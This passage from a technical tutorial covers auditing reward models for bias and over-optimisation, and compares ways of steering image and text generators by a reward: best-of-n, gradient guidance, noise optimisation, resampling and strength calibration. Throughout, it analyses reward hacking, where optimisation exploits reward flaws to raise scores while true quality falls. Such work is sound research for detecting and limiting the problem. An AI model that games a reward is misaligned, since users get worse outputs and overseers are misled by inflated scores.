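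Averaging the sizes of the biases without their signs would prevent the cancelling, but it would also hide their direction, so an audit should report each category separately. Even that may not be enough, because biases can also cancel within a category. Another collection, Winogender, contains sentences about people in various occupations, in versions that differ only in the pronoun. The reward model ArmoRM-8B scored the "she" version higher about as often as the "he" version. Yet on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes the most of the five, scoring the stereotype higher in about two thirds of the pairs. A reward that scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses would produce both results, though this is only one possible explanation.

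The wording of a test can also distort its result, so an auditor who tries only one wording can wrongly pass or fail a reward. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared stereotypical continuations with irrelevant ones, InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes best overall of the five reward models, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56 per cent of pairs. Steering by such a reward could produce text that avoids the stereotype by ignoring the question. But when they added an instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to about 13 per cent, and the model's overall leaning against stereotypes disappeared. In a test of commonsense morality, a similar change raised the accuracy of INF-ORM-70B, the largest of the five, from 39 to 99.6 per cent.

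### Search for the highest and lowest scores

Matched pairs test only what someone has thought to vary. Sorting a large collection by score and reading both ends can reveal what they miss. When the texts are very short, every possible output can be scored. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten leading open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

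Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open language models, ranked "LOVE" first and violent words and slurs last. The one built on Llama, Meta's family, ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of program code last. It also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, near the very bottom of its list and below "raping" at −10.68. Since "freedom" scored 3.36, exact steering at λ = 1 would multiply the odds of "freedom" relative to "homosexuals" by exp(14.67), or more than two million.

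Hardly anyone would name "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever, which explains a low score but not a rank below "raping". For a human comparison, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, made by 12,515 visitors to a website. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that training examples meant to teach harmlessness mention identity groups mostly in rejected answers, which would teach a reward model to lower an answer's score for the mention itself.

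Nobody can score every longer text, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each token. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a string and keeps swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. For the same question and the same Gemma-based model, it found that the word "LIFE" with two asterisks in front and a full stop behind scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. People probably don't value the asterisks that much. Many of the other high-scoring strings were ungrammatical or full of emojis. Such a search may miss worse extremes, and a base model might never produce the strings it finds.

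### Compare several rewards

If two rewards rank the same outputs differently, at least one of them departs from the true objective. Across the items from that website, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two of the ten models was 0.55, so two models ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. The average correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs. Swapping one leading reward for another is therefore likely to change the outputs noticeably.

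Agreement between rewards is weaker evidence, because they can share a mistake. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to public-opinion questions, then compared the scores with how different groups of people had answered. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly by closeness of match (average rank correlation 0.67). The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Replacing one model with another would therefore do little to change which groups' opinions score well.

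Reward models can share a bias because they have a common origin. Developers usually make a reward model by training a pretrained language model further on preference judgements. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the exhaustive search on the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. They compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". For positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower.

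The pretrained models show the same difference. For any two models p₁ and p₂, define the reward r(x) = log(p₂(x)/p₁(x)). Tilting p₁ by this reward at λ = 1 gives p₁(x) · p₂(x)/p₁(x) = p₂(x), so Llama can be treated as a version of Gemma steered by this reward. Christian and colleagues also weighted each token's reward by its average probability under the two models, so that junk tokens wouldn't dominate the list. For the "greatest thing" question, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried.

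They then trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two shrank early in training and then stayed roughly constant. More data reduced it further, but offsetting most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. That much data was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, a third family. Two published reward models, one from each of the original families, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method protects the pretrained model's language ability. A record of where a reward's judgements come from should therefore include the pretrained model, and a comparison should include rewards from different families.

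Choosing the reward with the highest rank on a public benchmark would give a more accurate reward but no assurance about gender or occupational bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked this for 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Higher scores went with better accuracy on safety, morality and ethics (rank correlation 0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37, p = 0.07). Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18 for gender and 0.51 for occupation, neither statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between model families and disappear within them.

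### What a pass shows

A reward passes if its scores agree with the written objective throughout the audit set. This is evidence about outputs like the ones in the set, but steering changes which outputs appear. Suppose a share ε of the base model's outputs are faulty, and the reward scores them Δ points above everything else. Exact steering raises their share to

ε · exp(λΔ) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(λΔ)).

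An auditor who checks 3,000 random outputs and finds no fault can be about 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in a thousand. But with ε = 0.001, Δ = 7 and λ = 1, the formula gives 52 per cent, so about half the steered outputs could be faulty even though the audit was correct. An audit of 1,000 random outputs would have only about one chance in a thousand of including output D from the worked example, which has a probability of one in a million.

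It helps to search for outputs with extreme scores as well as sample at random, because a search is guided by the score, while a random sample will rarely include outputs that the base model is unlikely to produce. The same audit also gives more assurance for some uses of the reward than for others. Best-of-n can multiply the share of a fault by at most n, so a fault that occurs in 0.1 per cent of base samples would appear in at most 1.6 per cent of best-of-16 outputs.

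In work on language models, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward's accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the outputs obtained by optimising against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that outputs under optimisation can differ substantially from those in the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that the two measures can be only loosely related. Among eight strong reward models, accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5 to 68.5 per cent, but the results of best-of-n selection ranged only from 51.2 to 53.8, and the most accurate model came fourth on those results.

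A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If the pair is valid and the objective is clear, the reward has ranked two outputs in the wrong order, though steering may never produce them. The reward can be repaired and audited again, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers a proof that scores on an audit set alone cannot certify a repair.

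## Choosing a steering method

The steering method largely determines how far samples move from the audited outputs. Methods also differ in how much compute they use, what they require of the reward, and how closely they approximate the reward-tilted distribution.

### The look-ahead that every method estimates

Uehara and colleagues treat the main steering methods as approximations of a single procedure. At each step of generation, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next state, where a state is a partly denoised image or an unfinished text. Exact steering multiplies that probability by a factor and rescales:

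p*(next | now) ∝ p(next | now) · exp(λ · V(next)), with V(x) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · r) | x].

E averages over all finished outputs the base model could still reach from state x. V, the soft value function, measures how promising an unfinished output is.

V differs from the average reward because it gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose a text model picks one of two opening sentences with equal probability. After opening A, the finished text always has reward 1. After opening B, it has reward 3 one time in five and reward 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. A method that compares average rewards favours A. Exact steering at λ = 2 weights A by exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and B by 0.2 × exp(6) + 0.8 ≈ 81.5, so it chooses B about 92 per cent of the time. Favouring B is right only if the texts with reward 3 deserve that score.

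### Selecting finished outputs

Best-of-n needs no look-ahead because it scores only finished outputs. The reward can be any program that returns a number, the n generations can run in parallel, and the method works with any base model, including one accessed through a hosted service. Each output kept requires n generations and n scores.

Best-of-n doesn't use the reward to guide generation, only to choose among finished samples. If the base model produces a suitable image once in 1,000 attempts, 50 attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, point out that the base model's quality also limits best-of-n for text, and that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect. Their alternative uses the reward's gradient to choose a few tokens to insert where the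 language model is uncertain about the next token.

Still, the same limit protects against many flaws in the reward. The method can select only from n ordinary samples of the base model, so a flaw matters only if it affects outputs among those samples. The right n depends on how strong the steering should be.

### Gradient guidance during denoising

Gradient guidance changes the image while it is forming. Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), and let v(x, t) be the direction that the base model computes for the unfinished image x. Each step of length Δ has two parts:

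x̂ = x + (1 − t) · v(x, t)

x_new = x + Δ · v(x, t) + c · ∇ₓ r(x̂)

The first line estimates the finished image by following the current direction all the way to the end. The second adds a push to the base model's normal step. The gradient ∇ₓ r(x̂) gives how much a small change to each number in x would raise the reward of the estimated image, and c sets the size of the push.

The reward must therefore be differentiable. Many image and text rewards are, but Uehara and colleagues note that rewards for molecules often aren't, because they come from physics simulations or use features such as molecular fingerprints (lists of which chemical fragments a molecule contains).

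Computing the gradient also takes a lot of computation. Because the guess depends on the base model's own output, the program has to work backwards through the reward model, the decoder that turns compressed data into pixels, and the entire generator at every step. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) goes back only as far as one of the generator's last layers. It lowers the reward by changing that layer's attention weights, which determine which parts of the image influence each other, and then steers away from the result. This takes 30 to 40 per cent less time than DPS, a standard form of gradient guidance. On a small model that needs only four steps, it still takes about 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 seconds without steering.

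Jeon and Kim also recorded measures that they did not steer by, with mixed results. Steering by PickScore with RadAG raised PickScore from 22.9 to 25.3 and the held-out ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.20. Steering by the LAION aesthetic predictor with FreeDoM, an older gradient method, raised the aesthetic score from 5.29 to 6.15 but lowered ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.03.

Gradient guidance can exploit a flaw in the reward that best-of-n selection would almost never find. Suppose an image consists of 786,432 numbers, and changing any one of them from 0 (black) to 1 (white) changes the reward by only 0.001. Moving every number by one brightness level out of 255, each in the direction that raises the reward, adds about 3 points. Under the usual preference formula, that turns an even choice into a 95 per cent preference, although nobody would see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly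 cancel out and typically shift the reward by about 0.003 points, and best-of-n can only choose among such random differences. Gradient guidance has less freedom than this calculation assumes, because the later denoising steps remove some of the added detail.

### What a single guess does to a bell curve

A single guess also sends the outputs to the wrong place in the bell-curve case that Dandapanthula and Boffi solved exactly. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the base model's outputs, let r(x) = −(x − a)² be the reward, and let s = λσ².

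The exact mean moves a fraction 2s/(1 + 2s) of the way from μ to a. Under one-guess guidance, the mean moves a fraction √(πs) · exp(−s) · erfi(√s) of the way, where erfi is the imaginary error function. The table lists these shifts and the remaining variance.

| s | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, one guess | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
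| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

At s = 1, exact steering stops two thirds of the way to the target, because going further would add more KL divergence than reward. One-guess guidance starts to overshoot the target at s ≈ 0.85, and at s = 1 it keeps much less variety than exact steering.

Average reward doesn't reveal the error in one-guess guidance. With μ = 0, σ² = 1, a = 2 and λ = 1, the average reward is −5 for the base model, −0.78 for exact steering and −0.16 for one-guess guidance, so the less accurate sampler looks better. However, its KL divergence from the base model is 2.9 nats, compared with 1.1 for exact steering. Steering is supposed to maximise average reward minus KL/λ, which is −3.04 for one-guess guidance and −1.88 for exact steering.

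The failure to allow for later pushes appears in the formulas as a missing denominator. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the finished outputs that are still possible at some moment. The exact push is proportional to

2λ(a − m) / (1 + 2λv),

while the average one-guess push is proportional to 2λ(a − m). The denominator makes the exact push gentler while much is undecided. With a single guess, the logarithm in V simply undoes the exponential. What remains is the slope of the reward, with no allowance for the spread of possible endings.

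Using more guesses per step helps, but slowly, because the exact average depends heavily on endings far out towards the target, which a few random guesses rarely include. The highest of 8 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for 1,000 draws and 4.9 for a million. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k guesses instead of one shifts the outputs by at most a constant times √(log k), whatever the number of dimensions. The constant is unspecified, so we can't calculate from the theorem how many guesses a particular image model needs, but closing a large gap takes exponentially many.

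Reward damping, the correction that kept the fox orange, restores the denominator by replacing λ at each moment with λ/(1 + 2λv), where v depends on t and σ². With λ = σ² = 1, the strength rises from a third of λ at the start to half at the midpoint and all of it at the end. This adds no computation and gives the exact result for this bell curve. Lowering λ by the same amount throughout does not give the exact result, because a constant strength of s ≈ 0.44 would move the mean by the correct two thirds but leave 41 per cent of the variance instead of 33.

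Nobody knows σ² for a real image model, so users have to tune it. In tests on FLUX.1, damped guidance with one guess matched or beat undamped guidance with eight guesses, at an eighth of the computation per step. One reward was the brightness inside a circle in the top right of the picture, minus the brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance raised this reward by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept him. With ImageReward as the reward, undamped guidance turned a requested split scene of a miner above and below ground into a single dramatic scene, and damping restored the split. These are selected pictures, with no count of failures.

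### Choosing between distant modes

Damping corrects the distribution within one cluster of outputs, or mode, but can't move probability between modes that lie far apart. To show this, Dandapanthula and Boffi used a base model with two equally likely and well-separated modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. Exact steering produces a positive output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which is 95 per cent at λR = 3. Gradient guidance produces one half the time, however large R is and however many guesses it uses, because the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

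A smoother reward doesn't fully solve the problem. The starting noise largely determines which mode an output heads for. Guesses of the finished output made partway through sampling usually fall in that mode, so a better mode elsewhere hardly affects the steering.

Best-of-n helps here because it compares outputs from several starting points. With n guided outputs, the chance of ending on the better side is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 per cent for n = 4. But this chance doesn't depend on how large the reward difference is. At λR = 0.5, exact steering would choose the better side only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for best-of-8. Best-of-n can therefore select the better side too often, just as guidance can over-concentrate.

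Dandapanthula and Boffi found the same pattern when they asked FLUX.1 for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward was based on a vision-language model's answer when asked whether the word was clearly readable. Guidance alone exploited the reward, damping improved the reward slightly, and best-of-n improved it a lot. Their formulas cover only Gaussians, Gaussian mixtures and simple rewards, so these image tests are the main evidence that the results carry over to image models.

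An accurate distribution is especially important in scientific uses. For example, reconstructing an image of a black hole from incomplete measurements should produce the full range of plausible images, not only the best-scoring one. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* proves that common guidance methods do not recover the correct distribution. It proposes estimators that do, and they become more accurate with more computation.

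### Optimising the starting noise

In a flow model the starting noise determines the image completely, so one can search for noise that leads to a high-scoring image. Noise optimisation generates a finished image G(z) from noise z, scores it, and works out how each number in z affected the score. It then updates the noise,

z ← z + α · ∇_z r(G(z)),

where α is the step size, and starts again. For models that add fresh noise along the way, it can adjust that noise too.

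This method scores only finished images, so it avoids the error of guessing from an unfinished one, but it needs many complete generations. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used 50 rounds of 100 denoising steps each, or 5,000 steps for one image. The method also has no built-in stopping point. Unless someone adds a penalty for moving away from the base model, it climbs towards the highest reward it can reach and doesn't sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

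Tang et al. (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found that plain direct noise optimisation (DNO) sometimes produced high-scoring images outside the base model's distribution. They added a penalty that keeps the optimised noise statistically similar to ordinary noise. This seems sufficient, since ordinary noise produces images typical of the base model.

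Limiting the noise does not reliably limit the images, for two reasons. First, Zhai and colleagues prove that two noise inputs can be close together while the distributions of images they lead to are far apart, and they show pairs of images that look completely different after a tiny change in the noise. Second, typical noise can lead to very untypical images. The one-in-a-million output D from the worked example also comes from some starting noise, and that noise may look like any other, in which case a limit on the noise would not exclude D.

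MIRA therefore puts the penalty on the images. Its loss, the quantity that the update reduces, is

−r(x) + β · KL( images from z ‖ images from z₀ ),

where z₀ is the original noise and β sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence directly for images. MIRA replaces it with a sum over the denoising steps,

Σ σ_t² · ( ‖s(x_t | z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖² ),

where σ_t² is the noise variance at step t and s is the model's score, its estimate of the direction in which the unfinished image becomes more probable. Both sums come from quantities that the model computes anyway. One weakness is that this difference can be negative, whereas a true KL divergence cannot. Zhai and colleagues leave open how closely it tracks the real divergence.

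The penalty made a large difference in their tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the steered images with 900 unsteered ones using CMMD, a statistic that is near zero when two sets of images are alike. CMMD was 0.281 for DNO, which puts its penalty on the noise, and 0.063 for MIRA. When the reward was for darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80 per cent of comparisons. On SDXL, a newer base model, MIRA's images were preferred in only 56 per cent, so the advantage depends on the setting.

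The constraint limits how far steering moves images from the base model, whatever the reward. A low β allows reward hacking, while a high β barely raises the reward. Even a good value of β does little against a flaw in the reward that affects ordinary images, such as a preference for one style of portrait, because favouring that style moves them only slightly.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the noise in a different way and needs no gradient. Ye, Duan and colleagues find that coarse patterns in the starting noise strongly shape the image, while fine-grained patterns have little visible effect. Their method therefore freezes the fine-grained part and searches over the coarse part. Each round draws a group of candidates, generates and scores a complete image from each, and centres the next round on the best of them. They argue that gradient methods such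 as DNO raise scores through fine-grained changes that nobody notices, which this search cannot make. The search would still follow a reward that favours the wrong layout or subject, because those depend on the coarse part.

### Resampling unfinished candidates

Best-of-n spends the same effort on good and bad candidates until they are finished. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of older statistical methods, drops unpromising candidates early and copies promising ones. A simple version for images works as follows:

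1. Start N candidates from different random noise.
2. Move each candidate one step with the base model, including the random part of the step.
3. Guess the finished image for each candidate and compute the reward r̂ of the guess.
4. Give each candidate the weight exp(λ · (r̂_new − r̂_old)).
5. Draw N candidates from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and return to step 2 until the images are finished.

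At λ = 2, a candidate whose predicted reward rises by 0.7 in a step has about four times the weight of one whose reward stays the same.

This version needs no gradient, so it suits molecules scored by docking software. It does need random steps, because copies of the same candidate would otherwise stay identical. *GLASS Flows* (2025) notes that most deployed image models sample without randomness because it is faster, which puts these methods at a disadvantage.

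*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) combines resampling with gradient guidance in a method called DAS. After each guided step, DAS corrects for the guidance by multiplying the candidate's weight by the probability of the step under the base model and dividing it by the probability under guidance. A candidate therefore receives a low weight if guidance has pushed it somewhere the base model is unlikely to go.

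DAS also uses tempering, where the steering strength starts at zero and grows to its full value. Like damping, tempering is used because early guesses about the finished image are unreliable. Kim and colleagues prove that DAS samples from the exact reward-tilted distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With a finite number, an upper bound on its statistical error is never larger with tempering than without.

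The experiments support tempering. Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the LAION aesthetic predictor and used ImageReward as a held-out measure. Without tempering, DAS over-optimised even with 32 candidates, and its ImageReward score was low. With tempering, 4 or 8 candidates were enough for high scores on both measures. In another test, DAS and a fine-tuning method could each query the aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times. DAS scored 6.77 on aesthetics and 1.25 on ImageReward, while fine-tuning scored 6.88 and −0.31. ImageReward is a human-preference model, so it would miss a bias that it shares with the aesthetic predictor.

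Zhai and colleagues compared several of these methods with MIRA, giving each the same computing time on 45 animal prompts. A vision-language model judged the pictures on fit to the prompt, realism and how well they met the reward. MIRA beat DAS on only 17 of the 45 prompts with the aesthetic reward, but on 36 with brightness and 35 with darkness, two rewards that ignore the prompt. Peak memory was about 24 gigabytes for DAS with 8 candidates, 9 for MIRA and 2.6 for best-of-50, which might decide the choice for someone with a modest graphics card.

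The noise search by Ramesh and Mardani also selects at every step, but within each image rather than across a group. Repeated selection can make a rare output much more common than best-of-n can. Choosing the better of two next steps can at most double the probability of any particular step, so over ten steps an output can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. Best-of-20 uses the same number of draws but can make an output at most 20 times as common. An audit that found a fault in fewer than one in 1,000 base outputs therefore gives little assurance that the fault will stay rare under repeated selection.

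### Resampling text

For text, the candidates are unfinished answers. The program extends each one by a token, a sentence or a reasoning step, scores it, and resamples. According to *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026), researchers first proposed this to improve the safety and abilities of language models and later extended it to mathematical reasoning.

Unfinished text is harder to score than an unfinished image. An image model can estimate a blurry version of the finished picture, but possible answers can't be averaged in the same way. A program can write several complete continuations and score those, which multiplies the computation. It can also use a process reward, a model trained to judge unfinished answers, but that model's errors add to those of the original reward. An ordinary reward model wasn't trained on unfinished answers, so it may give a sensible argument a low score only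 because the conclusion is missing.

Diffusion language models start with a fully masked text and fill in the words over several rounds. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* treats steering these models and steering image models as one problem with the same tilted target.

### The limits of exact steering

DAS becomes exact with infinitely many candidates, but results from complexity theory show that a good approximation can require more candidates than any practical computer could handle.

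Exact steering is easy when the reward is linear, r(x) = b · x. It needs only the base model's score, evaluated at a shifted point, plus a constant vector. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* gives this formula and also proves that steering can be intractable even for a reward as simple as r(x) = −(w · x)², which is higher the closer one weighted sum of x's coordinates is to zero.

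The proof uses the partition problem, which is to split a list of d whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The base model produces random lists of d plus and minus signs, where each sign assigns a number to one of the groups. The numbers are stored in w, scaled up so that any unequal split loses at least d + 5 points of reward. There are 2^d splits, but each unequal one keeps a weight of at most exp(−(d + 5)), so if an equal split exists, more than 99 per cent of the tilted distribution falls on equal splits. A fast and accurate sampler would then find one almost immediately, solving a problem for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

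The theorem rules out a method that is fast and exact for every base model and every simple reward. It is a worst-case result, with an artificial base model and possibly enormous numbers in w, so it doesn't show that steering FLUX.1 by ImageReward is hopeless. An algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers is also still possible. The reward in the bell-curve analysis has the same downward-curving shape as the one in the theorem, but an exact solution exists there only because the base distribution is simple.

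Moitra and colleagues show that the difficulty also depends on how one measures closeness to the base model. Under KL divergence, they can handle rewards that curve upwards and depend on only a few combinations of the numbers in an output x. Under Wasserstein distance, which penalises how far each output moves, rewards that curve downwards become tractable. In this second case, the sampler draws an ordinary output y and moves it to the nearby point x that maximises r(x) minus a penalty for moving.

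Under a KL penalty, a faulty reward can make a rare output common if it scores that output highly enough, however different the output is from everything else. Under a Wasserstein penalty, a faulty high score attracts only those outputs for which the gain in reward exceeds the penalty for the distance moved. However, pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice, so invisible changes found by following the reward's gradient would incur only a small penalty.

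### What a perfect sampler would do

The table compares the four families.

| Method | What the reward must provide | Main extra cost | Outputs a flaw can bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A score for finished outputs | n complete generations | Those among n ordinary draws |
| Gradient guidance | A gradient | Usually a backward pass through the generator at every step | Outputs the base model would practically never produce |
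| Noise optimisation | A gradient, or many scores for a search | Dozens of complete generations | Rare images, unless a penalty on the images prevents it |
| Resampling | A score for unfinished outputs; DAS also needs a gradient | Several generations at once, scored throughout | Rare outputs, through repeated selection |

For a reward that has passed only a small audit, best-of-n is the most cautious choice, as long as the base model produces good outputs often enough. If it doesn't, the choice depends on the kind of reward. Resampling without gradients suits docking scores, while damped guidance or DAS can be used with a differentiable image reward. Noise optimisation makes sense mainly when one image is worth a lot of computation, and then only with a constraint on the image itself.

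If the reward is faulty, a more accurate sampler can do more harm than a crude one. In the example of the two openings, suppose the endings with reward 3 are defective texts that the reward model scores too highly. The base model produces them in 10 per cent of its outputs. A crude sampler, which chooses the opening by average reward and then correctly tilts the ending, produces them in 31 per cent. An exact sampler produces them in 91 per cent because it follows the faulty reward without approximation error.

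## Setting the strength of the steering

A team also has to choose the strength of its steering method, which is set by n in best-of-n, λ in the reward-tilted distribution, and the guidance scale in gradient guidance. If the reward may be faulty, the team needs to know when to stop increasing the strength. Best-of-n is the easiest method to analyse because its effect on the scores has an exact formula.

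### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al.) explains over-optimisation in best-of-n as a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction for something of uncertain value has usually overestimated it. A score is the output's true value plus an error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large positive error. Suppose 16 outputs are equally good and the reward adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.8 points on average, even though the selected output is no better than the others.

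If the outputs differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a true value X and an independent error Z that both follow a bell curve. Of every point by which the winning score exceeds the average, the fraction

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

is real improvement on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Drawing more candidates still helps, though, so errors of this kind make the reward overstate the improvement without ever making the output worse.

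True value falls only when there is a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers. The model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps, so a search for high scores leads to answers that are too long.

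### What best-of-n does to the scores

Rank everything the base model might produce for a prompt by its reward, and let u be an output's percentile in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ gives the density of the selected percentile:

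n · u^(n−1).

The average selected percentile is n/(n + 1). The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the density,

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[log u] = −1/n under this density. As long as no two outputs have the same score, the result is the same for every prompt, base model and reward.

Now suppose that the reward ranks outputs correctly up to the 95th percentile, but the top 5 per cent are worthless outputs that it scores far too highly. The true value is then u up to 0.95 and zero above, and its average under best-of-n is

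∫₀^0.95 u · n · u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1).

| n | Average reward percentile | Average true value | Share from the faulty top | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.451 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.572 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.619 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.560 | 34% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.394 | 56% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 96% | 3.17 |

The true value peaks at n = 4. By n = 16 it is lower than with no steering, while the reward percentile is still rising.

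In this example, if a share ε at the top of the ranking is worthless, the best n is 1/√ε rounded down. Going from n to n + 1 candidates multiplies the average true value by (1 − ε)(n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)), which exceeds 1 exactly when n + 1 is less than 1/√ε. The best n is therefore 4 for a 5 per cent fault and 31 for a fault of one in a thousand. An audit that finds no faults in 3,000 random outputs puts ε below about one in a thousand, so it supports using about 31 candidates under these assumptions. Even then, up to 3 per cent of the selected outputs could be faulty. If a fault is harmful rather than merely worthless, the best n is smaller.

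### The shapes the curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues prove a general theorem about how true value changes with strength. It has three conditions:

- For any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger method's density to the weaker one's rises with the score.
- At any fixed strength, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with strength is continuous and rises with the score.
- The true value is bounded and never negative.

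Best-of-n satisfies the conditions on the density. For example, the rate in the second condition is 1/n + log u, which increases with u. The theorem then concludes that the average true value either moves in one direction as the strength increases or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four shapes, which depend on how the true value changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Shape | True value at the bottom | True value at the top |
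|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with the score | rises with the score |
| Reward hacking (up, then down) | rises | falls |
| Reward grokking (down, then up) | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

However, the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose outputs have true value 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. This example satisfies all three conditions. The average true value under best-of-n is 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength. The conclusion still holds if the true value changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it does in the 95 per cent example. In practice, someone who tests strengths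 up to some limit and finds a single peak learns little about what happens beyond it.

### Softer selection

Best-of-n always takes the top score. Soft best-of-n also draws n candidates, but it picks candidate i at random with probability

exp(λ · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ · rⱼ).

With three candidates at percentiles 0.20, 0.60 and 0.97 and λ = 2, the probabilities of choosing each are about 13, 28 and 59 per cent. At λ = 0 the reward has no effect on the choice, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n.

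The extra setting makes large n safer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a proof that, at a fixed λ, the KL divergence between the reward-tilted distribution and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Additional candidates therefore make the sampling more accurate without strengthening the tilt. In the 95 per cent example, tilting the percentiles with λ = 4.5 gives an average true value of 0.59, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n peaks at 0.62 but gives only 0.035 at n = 64.

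Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The chance that the winner lies below percentile u is u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), which gives the density

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)).

If the tilted distribution and best-of-Poisson have the same average reward percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson can also be set to any strength, whereas the KL divergence of ordinary best-of-n jumps from 0 to 0.19 nats when n goes from 1 to 2.

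This near-equality holds for tilting by percentile, not by raw score. Percentiles prevent a single extremely high score from dominating, as the one-in-a-million output D did in the worked example. But they also don't show when one output scored far above the next.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

The hacking threshold is the strength beyond which the true value falls. HedgeTune, the calibration procedure of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for it as follows:

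1. Draw a sample of outputs from the base model and score each one with both the reward and the true objective.
2. Replace each reward score by its percentile in the sample.
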